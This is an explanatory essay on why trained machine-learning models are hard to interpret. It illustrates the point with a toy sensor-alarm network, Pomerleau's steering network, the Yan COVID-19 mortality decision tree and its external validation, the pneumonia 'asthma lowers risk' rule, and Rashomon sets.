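# The black-box problem in machine learning: why failures are hard to list and repairs hard to certify

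## What is known and what is unknown about a trained model

The black-box problem in machine learning is that people can build a model, inspect every number inside it and still not know what rules it uses to reach its answers. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. Its builders choose a general form of program with many adjustable numbers, rather than writing rules for spotting a tumour or continuing a sentence. An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers until the program does well on a large stock of examples. The resulting program works, often better than anything the builders could have written by hand, but it comes with no description of the rules its numbers encode.

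In engineering, a black box is any device that people study only through its inputs and outputs. In machine learning, the term covers a model whose decision rules are unknown, either because the owner keeps its internals secret or because nobody can interpret them. Someone whose bank has refused a loan may want an explanation, and a scientist may want to learn about the world from a model that predicts it well. More practically, people want to know how a model can fail before they rely on it, and once they have fixed a failure, they want to know that the repair worked and did no damage elsewhere. Knowing how an ordinary machine works helps a great deal with both tasks, but engineers mostly do not know the rules that a trained model's arithmetic carries out, even though they know the arithmetic completely.

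### How training sets the weights

Most of the models in question are neural networks. A neural network consists of simple units, the neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

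ReLU leaves a neuron's total unchanged if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The result goes to neurons in the next layer, and the last layer produces the model's output. The weights and biases are the model's parameters, and once they are set, they determine the output for every possible input.

Training is the search for good parameters. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the standard version, supervised learning, in which every example comes with its right answer. Researchers first choose an architecture, meaning the number of neurons, their layout and the function each applies. The weights start at initial values that are typically random. The network then produces answers for the training examples, and a loss function measures how far they are from the right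 ones as a single number. The learning algorithm repeatedly changes the weights a little in whatever direction lowers that number. The researchers then try the network on a test set of examples kept out of training. They usually put the network to use if it does well, and otherwise change the settings and train again.

Suppose that, during training, a network gives a score of −1 on an example where the right score is +1, and the loss is the square of the difference, which is 4. One parameter, b, is a constant that the network adds to its score, and it is currently −3. Raising b raises the score by the same amount, so the slope of the loss with respect to b is 2 × (−1 − 1) = −4. The usual method, gradient descent, subtracts a small multiple of the slope from the parameter. With a multiple of 0.1, b moves from −3 to −2.6. If nothing else changes, the score rises to −0.6 and the loss falls to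 2.56. Real training adjusts all the parameters at once in this way, and repeats the process for many examples. No person or program formulates a rule for scoring examples at any point, and b changes only because the change reduces the error.

The training procedure and the arithmetic of neurons make up the *general mechanism*, which is known and is the same for every network of a given kind. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers have access to the architecture, the data, the objective and the update rule, and can record every weight at every step. They attribute the difficulty of forming a theory to complexity and reject the word "opacity". Stein and Raidl use the term "learning opacity" to mean that researchers with full access to training still do not understand how the weights evolve. The disagreement seems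 to be mostly about vocabulary, since both papers hold that researchers have complete access to training but do not fully understand it.

Stein and Raidl trace the opacity of trained networks to features of the training process. Small differences in the starting weights can grow into large ones, because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. Training is also sensitive to the data throughout. They think these features are inherent to how networks learn and can't be removed without changing the method into a different one, so some of the opacity may be permanent. Simon and colleagues are more hopeful, but the theory they expect would mainly predict coarse, aggregate quantities, such as overall performance. They compare a theory of everything in a network to a map at the full resolution of the world, which would be of little use. So even they do not promise that anyone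 will be able to predict, from how a network is trained, the particular rules it will learn.

### A network small enough to read

Those particular rules are the model's *learned logic*, and the easiest way to see how they differ from the general mechanism is to take a network with almost nothing in it. Two thermometers sit in the same tank and give readings x and y. Suppose training has produced a network with two ReLU neurons and one output:

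h1 = ReLU(x − y)

h2 = ReLU(y − x)

alarm if h1 + h2 − 1 > 0

Here is what it computes for four pairs of readings.

| x | y | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1 | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0 | 20.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 | no |
| 20 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 2 | yes |
| 23 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 | −1 | no |

The network multiplies its inputs by 1 or −1, adds the results, sets negative totals to zero, adds again and compares the final sum with zero. This description includes every step, but with different numbers it would also fit every other network of this shape, including ones that do something quite different.

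Whichever reading is higher, one neuron outputs the difference between the two readings and the other outputs zero, so h1 + h2 equals |x − y|. The learned logic is therefore to sound the alarm when the two sensors disagree by more than 1. If one sign is flipped, so that the output uses h1 − h2 − 1, the general mechanism stays the same but the learned logic changes. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the network now sounds the alarm only when x exceeds y by more than 1, and the alarm stays off when the second sensor reads far too high.

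Anyone who knows the rule can work out what the original network will get wrong without trying any inputs. If both sensors drift upward together, the gap stays small and the alarm stays silent however hot the readings get, as in the last row of the table. If someone replaces one thermometer with one that reports in Fahrenheit, the alarm will sound almost constantly. Each of these is a failure mode, a kind of input on which the model goes wrong for a common reason.

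An engineer can also use the rule to predict what a repair will do. If operators are tired of alarms over harmless gaps of about 1.5 degrees, the engineer might change the −1 to −2, so that the alarm sounds only when the gap is above 2 degrees. Every case with a gap above 1 and up to 2 degrees then switches from alarm to silence, and no other case changes. If some of those gaps were signs of a real fault, the engineer knows to look in that range for regressions, which are cases the model got right before the repair and gets wrong after it.

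The most obvious obstacle to reading a large network in the same way is its size. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a philosophical essay on machine learning, gives the example of a network with 175 billion parameters. A reader who spent one second on each would need about 5,500 years. But size may be the lesser difficulty, because the reading above relied on things that a large network lacks.

The reading of the small network considered two cases, x higher or y higher, and in each case one neuron outputs zero. A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off neurons, each with its own formula. For 300 neurons that is about 10⁹⁰ combinations, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Many of them never occur (in the small network h1 and h2 are never both positive), but the rest are too many to check by hand. The reading also depended on the names of the inputs.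 The word "disagree" made sense only because x and y were known to be sensor readings. A neuron deep inside a large network takes in the outputs of many other neurons, which have no labels.

A neural network spreads each piece of what it has learned across many connections. In Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, machine-learning researcher Pierre Baldi compares locating one piece to asking where in the brain the first digit of a phone number is. The digit is probably in a bunch of synapses rather than in any particular one. Recovering learned logic from weights and internal activity is hopeless by hand, but interpretability, the branch of research that attempts it, has built tools and had some success with parts of large networks.

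A computer can correctly trace every step a trained model takes for any given input. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) that following one path from an input to an output is different from understanding the whole. Someone with the weights could predict each neuron's response to a new picture, and so the final classification, and still not know why the network got the picture right or how much each neuron contributed. In the two-sensor network, tracing the second row of the table gives the numbers 0, 3 and 2, but doesn't show that the network detects disagreement between the sensors.

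### Withheld models and unreadable ones

People call a model a black box either because its workings are secret or because no one understands them. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is a black box because it is proprietary. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, take this example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and add that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS is not too complicated to understand. If its owner published it, outsiders could presumably read it. Anyone can download and run a large network with published weights, but even its makers cannot state its rules. Disclosure solves only the problem of secrecy, although it lets more people try to work out a network's rules.

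In 2016 Jenna Burrell divided opacity more finely, into three sources summarised by Doboszewski and Elder. These are corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the system itself. Any of them could hide the logic of the two-sensor alarm. A manufacturer might sell it in a sealed case, a plant manager might have the formulas but not know how to read them, or the two neurons might be among a billion others. Legal action can help with secrecy and teaching with illiteracy, so scale is the hardest source to overcome. Burrell, quoted by Creel, attributes this last kind of opacity to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

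Creel sets aside secrecy and illiteracy, asks what can remain hidden from skilled people with full access, and distinguishes three forms of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that take inputs to outputs. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, on particular hardware and data. For the alarm, functional transparency is knowing that it responds to a gap of more than 1. Structural transparency is seeing how two clipped differences combine to make an absolute value. Run transparency might mean knowing that a loose cable fed the network a string of zeros on Tuesday night. Creel's own example for run transparency is a telescope on a high-altitude balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt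 the data although nothing is wrong with the program.

Having one of these does not guarantee having another. Creel notes that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms: the one that does the learning and the one that training produces. "The algorithm is public" may be true only of the learning algorithm, in which case a person can have full functional transparency about that algorithm and none about the learned one.

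Florian Boge drew nearly the same distinction in 2022, separating opacity about *how* a network learns from opacity about *what* it has learned. Stein and Raidl's learning opacity belongs on the "how" side. An example of the "what" side comes from Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, in Scientific American. A network trained on old mammograms, with labels for which women went on to develop breast cancer, might come to rely on a tissue marker that does predict cancer but that no doctor has noticed. A complete theory of gradient descent would not tell the doctors what the marker was. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls this kind of problem "representational opacity". As *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) explains it, we know the general forms that networks can take, but the content of the model that a network builds is only implicit,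 and often nobody knows how to make it explicit.

To find a model's failures, it is more important to know what rule the model follows than how it learned that rule. In the two-sensor network, the rule and some knowledge of the alarm's purpose were enough to list what the alarm would miss and what a repair would change, without any reference to the network's training history. Because the purpose is easy to overlook, even a model that anyone can read may surprise people. For example, staying silent when both sensors read 90 is a failure only if somebody wanted an alarm for an overheated tank.

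### From unknown logic to unlisted failures

The trouble with failures and repairs can now be put as an argument:

1. To work out where a model will go wrong, without trying inputs, a person needs its learned logic.
2. Nobody has the learned logic of a large neural network.
3. So people must find its failures by trying inputs, one failure at a time.
4. For the same reason they cannot check a repair against the cause of the failure. They can only check that the failures they have already seen have stopped, and that a sample of other cases still comes out right.

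In 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a neural network to steer a Humvee using camera images of the road recorded while he drove. According to Scientific American, everything seemed to go well until the vehicle came to a bridge and swerved, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. Only extensive testing of the network's responses to different images revealed the reason. The network had been using the grass at the roadside to determine the road's direction, so it steered incorrectly when it reached the bridge.

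Until the car swerved at the bridge, a driver could hardly have told whether the network was following the road or the grass beside it. The swerve revealed a failure but not its cause. If Pomerleau had simply trained the network on pictures of bridges until it crossed them safely, it would have passed the test it had failed, but it might still have been following grass everywhere else and could have gone wrong on the next road with bare verges. Once the cause is known, a driver can predict trouble on such roads before reaching them, and anyone repairing the network can check whether its steering still depends on grass. Pomerleau found the cause by testing the network extensively after the failure, and that network was tiny by present standards.

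Suppose a programmer writes the tank alarm by hand as "sound the alarm if x − y > 1", forgetting that y might be the higher reading. When the second sensor reads too high and the alarm stays silent, the programmer can open the file, find the line and see which cases it gets wrong, namely all those in which y exceeds x by more than 1. Changing the condition to |x − y| > 1 corrects those cases and affects no others. If other parts of the program use the result, a search will find them. The flipped sign in the two-sensor network is the same fault, and a patient reader could find it too, because the network has so few weights. In a large network, there is usually no faulty line to find. *The Metaphysics We Train* makes this point about face recognition, where the features emerge during training and no line of code sets out how the network recognises a face.

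Hand-written software can be disorderly too. Creel describes climate models that have grown by accretion over the years and are full of kludges, local fixes that make the program run but have no scientific justification. Creel also reports that two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, contained errors that nobody noticed until scientists ran the same model on both and compared the results. This was black-box testing, even though people had written the code and could read it. The comparison revealed coding errors, however, which a programmer can locate and correct. Large software can be as hard to survey as a network, but each piece was written to do something, so a fault is a departure from what somebody intended. A network's weight has no intended value, because gradient descent set it where the loss was lower.

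Step 1 of the argument may be too strong. A mathematician can sometimes prove that a function never exceeds some limit without being able to say what the function does, and the same might hold for networks. Step 2 is a claim about the state of research and could become less true every year. The most direct challenge comes from philosophers who deny that trust requires understanding. According to computational reliabilism, a view Doboszewski and Elder describe sympathetically, researchers may believe the results of a process if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if no one understands how it works. People relied on microscopes on much the same basis.

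Doboszewski and Elder defend trusting opaque methods in astronomy, where teams are considering using machine learning to turn sparse radio data into images of black holes. But they say astronomers should do so only where other methods provide independent checks on the results, and that these checks establish reliability only for a specified range of conditions. That seems right, but it doesn't make failures easier to list. Pomerleau's network had a good record on the roads it had driven, but nobody knew that its reliability depended on there being grass beside the road.

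## Why a decision tree can be read without being understood

The two-sensor alarm is readable because it has only two neurons, but a few kinds of model stay readable at a useful size. The best known is the decision tree, a series of questions about a case in which each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. The questions usually compare a measurement with a cut-off value, called a threshold, and the predictions at the ends of the branches are called leaves. Anyone who can follow a flowchart can read the logic a small tree has learned and work out what it will predict for any case.

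A reader can know which rule a tree follows without knowing why the rule works. The reason matters because it determines where the rule will stop working. If a tree predicts death for patients above a certain enzyme level, a doctor can apply the rule at once but can't tell from the tree whether the level reflects how the disease damages the body, how one hospital treated its patients, or who happened to be in the sample.

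### How a tree learner picks a threshold

A tree learner is a program that builds a tree from cases whose outcomes are known. It tries every cut on every measurement, scores how well each cut separates the outcomes, and keeps the best. A common score is Gini impurity, which measures how mixed a group is:

G = 1 − Σp²

Here p is the share of the group with a given outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. A group of only survivors has an impurity of 1 − 1² = 0. A group in which half survived and half died has an impurity of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5, the highest possible with two outcomes. The score of a cut is the average impurity of the two groups it creates, weighted by their sizes.

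In an invented example, four of eight patients survived, with readings of 200, 240, 280 and 320 on a blood marker, and four died, with readings of 360, 400, 440 and 480. The learner usually tries the midpoints between neighbouring readings as thresholds.

| Cut | Below the cut | Above the cut | Weighted impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 1 survivor | 3 survivors, 4 deaths | 0.43 |
| 260 | 2 survivors | 2 survivors, 4 deaths | 0.33 |
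| 300 | 3 survivors | 1 survivor, 4 deaths | 0.20 |
| 340 | 4 survivors | 4 deaths | 0 |
| 380 | 4 survivors, 1 death | 3 deaths | 0.20 |
| 420 | 4 survivors, 2 deaths | 2 deaths | 0.33 |
| 460 | 4 survivors, 3 deaths | 1 death | 0.43 |

For the cut at 300, the upper group has an impurity of 1 − (0.2² + 0.8²) = 0.32. It holds five of the eight patients and the lower group is pure, so the score is 5/8 × 0.32 = 0.20. The cut at 340 separates the outcomes perfectly, so the learner keeps it.

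No patient had a reading of 340, and any cut between 320 and 360 would have worked equally well on these eight people. If we add one more survivor, with a reading of 350, the midpoints on either side of that reading are 335 and 355. Only 355 separates the survivors from those who died, so the threshold moves to 355. The prediction for a future patient with a reading of 345 then changes from death to survival, although nobody has learned anything new about the disease. The threshold depends on which patients are in the sample, and nothing in the tree gives a cause for it.

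Suppose instead that the ninth patient survived with a reading of 500, perhaps because an unrelated injury had raised the marker. The best first cut is still 340. The learner repeats the procedure within each group that is still mixed, and in the upper group it finds a perfect cut at 490. The finished tree predicts that patients below 340 survive, those between 340 and 490 die, and those above 490 survive. It fits all nine patients, but no doctor would believe the last leaf. Practitioners guard against this by requiring a minimum number of cases in each leaf, or by pruning leaves that add little accuracy. These precautions remove leaves that rest on one odd patient, but they wouldn't remove an implausible leaf that rests on hundreds.

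### A COVID-19 tree with three questions

In *An Interpretable Mortality Prediction Model for COVID-19 Patients*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the records of 485 patients in Wuhan. They fitted a single tree with XGBoost, a program that normally adds together the outputs of many trees. XGBoost also compares candidate cuts and keeps the best, but it scores them by how much they reduce the model's loss instead of by Gini impurity.

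The tree uses three blood tests. Lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) is an enzyme that leaks out of damaged cells, C-reactive protein (CRP) rises with inflammation, and lymphocytes are a type of white blood cell, measured here as a percentage of all white cells. The software company Trisotech has written out an early version of the rule as a decision table in *COVID19 Mortality Risk Yan*, which is the source of the death rates given below for each leaf.

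| LDH (U/L) | CRP (mg/L) | Lymphocytes (%) | Death rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 or more | any | any | 98% | death |
| below 365 | below 41.2 | any | 0% | survival |
| below 365 | 41.2 or more | above 14.7 | 25% | survival |
| below 365 | 41.2 or more | 14.7 or less | 85% | death |

This is the whole model. Medicine can explain why a higher LDH signals greater risk. Li, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Elevated Lactate Dehydrogenase (LDH) level as an independent risk factor*, point out that LDH in the blood rises sharply when the body is short of oxygen or inflamed, and COVID-19 causes both. But medicine gives no reason to prefer a threshold of 365 to one of 350 or 380. Chowdhury, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *An Early Warning Tool for Predicting Mortality Risk of COVID-19 Patients*, reanalysed the data of 375 of the Wuhan patients and found a median LDH at admission of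 250 among survivors and 567 among those who died. The two groups overlapped widely, with one survivor at 799 and one death at 188. Any threshold will therefore misclassify some patients, and the best one depends on which patients are in the overlap.

Yan and colleagues reported that the tree predicted outcomes with more than 90% accuracy, on average about ten days ahead. That is less impressive than it sounds, because only 13 of the 110 patients in their separate test group died, so predicting survival for everyone would have been 88% accurate. The share of deaths a model identifies is more informative, but with only 13 deaths that figure is very uncertain. When other researchers refitted the same kind of tree 1,000 times, each on a different random 70% of the training patients, the share of test-group deaths it identified ranged from 62% to 100%.

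The "ten days" figure also needs care. Yan's team fitted the tree to patients' final blood samples, as Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2021) note in *Reliable and Interpretable Mortality Prediction With Strong Foresight in COVID-19 Patients*. The rule therefore describes the blood of people who are close to death or ready to go home, but a doctor deciding whom to treat first needs to know what the blood looks like much earlier. *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* reports that the tree's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of actual cases found, fell from 0.97 one day before the outcome to 0.68 at 17 days. The same paper argues that the published figures on consistency over time gave more weight to samples taken near the outcome, because there were more of them. Chowdhury and colleagues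 add that the time to outcome varied widely around the ten-day average, since some patients reached the hospital 32 days before their outcome and others died on the day they arrived.

The tree shows none of this, because none of its splits tests how long the patient has been ill. Someone could memorise all four leaves and still use the rule on the wrong day of the illness.

### The same tree in other hospitals

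Three groups soon tested the rule on their own patients and published the results in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which had published the original. Quanjel and colleagues tested it in the Netherlands, Dupuis and colleagues in French intensive care units, and Barish and colleagues in New York. Dupuis's team concluded that the rule had limited applicability to intensive care, and Barish's that it had limited clinical utility. Masvekar, Kosa and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality*, say that it failed to validate in the Dutch patients. AONL's *COVID-19 severity prediction tools limited by inadequate datasets*, summarizing a STAT News article, mentions a Wuhan model, probably this one, that was "no better than a roll of the dice" in New York.

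In *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*, Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues (2022) later ran the rule on the Dutch, French and original Yan data and compared it with a model that used only the patient's age. The scores below are for balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of deaths predicted correctly and the share of survivors predicted correctly. Guessing scores 0.5.

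| Patients | Deaths | Yan's tree | Age alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 154 of 344 | 0.865 | 0.759 |
| Netherlands | 61 of 305 | 0.594 | 0.750 |
| France, intensive care | 42 of 116 | 0.601 | 0.648 |

In Wuhan, the tree was clearly a better predictor than age alone, but it had the advantage of being tested largely on patients whose data had been used to build it. In the two European groups, it was a worse predictor than age.

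Because the tree is readable, the reason is fairly easy to find. Chatterjee and colleagues give the median and quartiles of each blood test in each group. In Wuhan, three-quarters of the survivors had an LDH of 312 or less, below the tree's threshold of 365. In the Netherlands, a quarter of the survivors had an LDH of 433 or higher. In the French intensive care units, the median survivor had an LDH of 389, so the tree's first split alone predicted death for at least half of the survivors there.

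The quartiles also show that the death rate in the first leaf, marked 98% in the table of leaves, was at most 53% for the French patients. At least 37 of the 74 French survivors were above 365, so even if all 42 French patients who died were above it too, the rate would be 42 out of 79. The same calculation gives at most 50% for the Dutch patients. People sick enough for intensive care have abnormal blood whether or not they go on to die, and the other two questions did not help tell the two groups apart in France. The median lymphocyte percentage was 9 both for survivors and for those who died, and CRP hardly differed between them.

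Yan's team published a reply to the three letters. There is a reasonable defence of the tree, but it relies on facts that a reader could not have learned from the tree itself. Its makers fitted it to patients from one region in the first weeks of a new disease, using final samples, and nobody should have expected it to sort people who were all critically ill. Treatment of COVID-19 also changed during 2020, so a blood result associated with death in January might not have been by summer. Laboratories measure LDH by different methods with different normal ranges, so a reading of 365 may not mean the same thing in two hospitals. The Fahrenheit thermometer in the tank was an extreme case of this.

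Yan's model was not unusually bad. *Predicting In-Hospital Mortality in Severe COVID-19* reports a test of 25 published COVID-19 death predictors on 444 patients at a single site. Each was scored by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who lived. The published models had scored between 0.71 and 1 on the patients used to build them, but the 25 scored between 0.654 and 0.806 on the new patients. Masvekar and colleagues built a model that combined LDH, CRP and lymphocytes with age and sex. Its AUC fell from 0.91 in the group they built it on to 0.60 in a later group of critically ill Italians, and the uncertainty range for that second figure included 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

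Other researchers' thresholds for LDH suggest that the best cut-off depends on the outcome being predicted. Li and colleagues looked for the best cut-offs in 203 patients from four hospitals in Hubei, the province that contains Wuhan. For predicting death, the best cut-off was 359.5, very close to Yan's 365, and it identified 15 of the 16 patients who died. Yan's threshold therefore held beyond one hospital's records, at least within the province. For predicting *severe disease* in the same patients, the best cut-off was 277, which is about the top of the healthy range, put at 280 by Masvekar and colleagues. Because 277 and 365 are cut-offs for different outcomes, they should not be compared as rival estimates of a danger level.

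Li and colleagues' best CRP cut-off for death was 91.39, more than double Yan's 41.2. But Yan's tree uses CRP only when LDH is below 365, so its threshold was chosen to divide the milder cases, while Li and colleagues' divides all patients. A threshold below the top of a tree applies only to the patients whom the earlier splits send to it, so calling Yan's figure "the danger level for CRP" would change its meaning.

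### The asthma rule

The COVID-19 tree failed on different patients. A readable rule can also be wrong in a more dangerous way, when it is true of the patients it was learned from. The standard example comes from a mid-1990s pneumonia project that Caruana worked on and later described with Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project aimed to predict each patient's risk of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

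The researchers tried several kinds of model on the same records. One was a program that learned if-then rules, and among its rules was this one:

HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x)

In other words, a pneumonia patient who also has asthma is less likely to die. Doctors on the project found this absurd, because asthma is a disease of the airways, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals knew that pneumonia was dangerous for asthmatics and usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients.

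The rule was thus correct about past patients, but hospitals meant to use it to decide whom to send home. The records showed the risk to asthmatics who got fast, intensive treatment. Hospitals needed to know the risk to asthmatics who didn't get it, and the data included hardly any such patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have withheld the treatment that had kept asthmatics' risk low.

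Ordinary testing would not have revealed this. Test patients from the same hospitals would have received the same treatment, so asthmatics among them would also have died less often, and a model with the asthma rule would have scored better than one without it. Image classifiers can similarly pass their tests by relying on a misleading pattern. Doctors caught the asthma rule because they could read it and knew how hospitals treated asthmatics, which was not in the data.

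The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a weighted score. The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression because they judged the network too risky to use on patients. The bad rule about asthma came from a different model, but the network was trained on the same records, so it had presumably learned the same pattern and any others like it.

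The researchers could have dealt with the asthma problem, and could have checked for it by switching the asthma entry in a patient's record from no to yes and watching whether the network's risk estimate fell. According to Caruana and colleagues, the worry was about the problems nobody had thought of. The asthma problem was known only because a different, readable model had revealed it. The researchers could have switched each of the dozens of entries in a record one at a time, but in a neural network the effect of one entry can depend on all the others. A harmful rule might apply only to, say, young patients with a certain combination of results, and nobody would know to try that combination.

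It is hard to say whether they chose correctly. The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 is large, and a model that ranks patients less accurately will also send home some people who then die. The researchers accepted a measured loss of accuracy to avoid a danger whose size they couldn't measure. Somebody who thought the hidden rules were probably few and not very harmful could reasonably have chosen the more accurate model.

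Caruana and colleagues' own answer, two decades later, was a model that is readable and about as accurate as the opaque ones. It is a generalised additive model with some pairs of inputs:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + (terms for selected pairs of inputs)

Each f is a curve, learned from the data, that converts one fact about the patient into points of risk. The curve for age can rise, flatten and rise again. Because the model only adds the points together, a doctor can see everything an input contributes by looking at its curve and any pair terms that include it, which can be drawn as coloured grids. On pneumonia records, the model did at least as well as random forests, which average the votes of many trees and are far too large to read. It also learned to assign lower risk to patients with asthma, and had similar-looking rules for other chest conditions.

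This time the researchers could edit the model. In an invented example, asthma contributes −0.4 to a patient's score and everything else contributes −2.0, for a total of −2.4. The score is on the log-odds scale, so the model converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−score), which gives a risk of death of 8.3%. If a doctor sets the asthma term to zero, the score becomes −2.0 and the risk 11.9%. If the doctor decides that asthma should add 0.3, the risk is 15.4%. Provided that no pair term involves asthma, the edit moves every asthmatic's score by the same amount and leaves everybody else's prediction unchanged, which editing the weights of a neural network does not guarantee.

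Changing the asthma term in the trained model is a better repair than deleting the asthma column and training again. After deletion, asthmatics would still have died less often in the records, so the new model could assign the lower risk to anything that tends to go with asthma, such as wheezing. But the correct value for the term has to come from medical judgement, because the records barely contain the patients it is about. The repaired model will also probably score worse on the old records than the faulty one did.

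### Many models for the same data

The asthma rule was a real pattern, but some of what a reader finds in a tree reflects only which of many equally good trees the learning algorithm happened to return.

Suppose that, among the eight invented patients, the four survivors all had lymphocytes above 15% and the other four all had them below 15%. A tree that tests only whether the blood marker is above 340 classifies all eight correctly, and so does a tree that tests only lymphocytes. The learning algorithm will choose between them by some arbitrary tie-break, such as which column comes first in the file. For a new patient with a marker reading of 400 and lymphocytes at 25%, the marker tree predicts death and the lymphocyte tree predicts survival, and the data provide no reason to prefer either.

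The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film. The collection of models that fit about equally well is the Rashomon set. If L* is the lowest loss that any model of a certain kind can reach, and ε is a small tolerance, the set contains every model f of that kind for which

L(f) ≤ L* + ε

In an interview with Ella Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Cynthia Rudin explains that a dataset is likely to have many good models that are completely different from each other. As a result, she says, a variable that matters a great deal in one good model may not matter at all in another. To find out whether the data require that variable, researchers need to look across the whole set of good models.

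Research on COVID-19 shows how easily the choice of variables can change. Chowdhury and colleagues, using admission samples from the Wuhan records, chose five predictors, adding age and the percentage of neutrophils, another white cell, to the three Yan's team had used. They also tried two ways of filling gaps in the records, which produced different lists of the ten most useful markers, with 15 different markers between them. Bai and colleagues, with 1,352 patients from another Wuhan hospital, chose a different five, including an enzyme that appears in neither of the other models. *Clinical characteristics and a decision tree model to predict death outcome* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a tree for severe cases built from LDH, CRP and the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes.

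It's not surprising that these models differ. Li and colleagues found that LDH and CRP were strongly correlated with the other blood measures that separated severe from milder cases. When a patient's organs begin to fail, many results become abnormal together, so a learning algorithm can substitute one for another with little loss of accuracy. The models don't strictly form a Rashomon set, because the teams used different patients or took samples at different times.

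So a variable may matter even if a tree leaves it out. Yan's tree leaves out age because age added little to the three blood tests in Yan's sample. That did not show whether age would matter in the Netherlands, where age alone predicted death much better than the tree did.

### Conditions that make no difference

Even a single prediction from a decision tree is harder to explain than it looks. The obvious explanation is the path that led to it. For a patient with an LDH of 300, a CRP of 90 and lymphocytes at 10%, Yan's tree predicts death, and the path is LDH below 365, CRP at least 41.2 and lymphocytes at most 14.7%.

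A doctor or relative who heard this might wrongly suppose that the low LDH affected the prediction. With these CRP and lymphocyte results, the tree predicts death whatever the LDH, because an LDH of 365 or higher would have led straight to the same prediction. Similarly, the CRP result is irrelevant in the leaf that predicts survival for patients with LDH below 365, CRP of 41.2 or more and lymphocytes above 14.7%, because the tree would also have predicted survival with a lower CRP. Two of the tree's four paths therefore contain a condition that makes no difference to the prediction.

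Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) study this problem in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. They argue that an explanation should be a set of conditions that guarantees the prediction, with no condition that could be removed without losing the guarantee. They prove that for some functions every possible tree has paths with superfluous conditions, and that the excess can be arbitrarily large. They also found redundant paths throughout the trees they examined, including many published by others.

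A path through a decision tree can include many conditions that are irrelevant to the result. For example, a tree might reject a machine part if it has any one of ten defects, and check for them in order. A part with only the tenth defect gets nine "no" answers and then a "yes". Only the tenth answer matters, but someone who took the whole path as the reason would think the part failed partly because it didn't have the other nine defects, such as rust.

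Superfluous conditions in a decision tree mislead people who read one path at a time, but someone who has the whole tree can find and remove them. Izza and colleagues provide fast algorithms for this, and a person can do it by hand for Yan's tree, which reduces to one rule: predict death if LDH is at least 365, or if CRP is at least 41.2 and lymphocytes are at most 14.7%. Their conclusion that decision trees aren't interpretable, if "interpretable" means having short explanations, therefore seems too harsh for trees in general.

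### What a complete list of rules makes possible

Rudin has made the best-known case for readable models in decisions that matter, based partly on work with Con Edison, which runs New York City's electricity grid. The task was to predict which equipment would fail, using data that included badly written repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Rudin told Scallan that an opaque model was a disaster and that the repairs it recommended made no sense. Rudin then switched to very simple models and showed them to the company's engineers, who could see what was wrong with both the models and the data. After these problems were corrected, the simple models were more accurate than the opaque ones had ever been.

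Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models must give up accuracy, arguing that in many important problems, such as lending, criminal justice and much of medicine, the outcomes are too noisy for complexity to help. Two patients with identical test results may have different outcomes, and a model complex enough to account for both is mostly fitting chance. Noise makes it harder to tell good models apart, so more of them fit about equally well, and some of those will be simple. Rudin and colleagues have proved versions of this under what Rudin calls very general conditions. Having many such models also lets people look for one that meets a further requirement, such as fairness. The pneumonia work fits Rudin's view of accuracy, since the additive model matched the opaque methods, although plain logistic regression had fallen well short of the neural network.

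The argument doesn't extend to every problem, since nobody has written a short tree that steers a car from camera images or continues a sentence. Trees are also readable only when they are small. A tree three yes-or-no questions deep has at most 8 leaves, but one 20 questions deep can have more than a million.

Within those limits, a readable model gives people a complete list of what it will do, which a large network does not. Yan's tree has four leaves, and every patient who has these three blood tests falls into exactly one of them. A hospital can ask a committee whether each leaf makes sense, and count how many of its past patients in each one died. A tester can take cases from every branch and know that no branch is missing. Two doctors who disagree can at least point to the leaf they disagree about.

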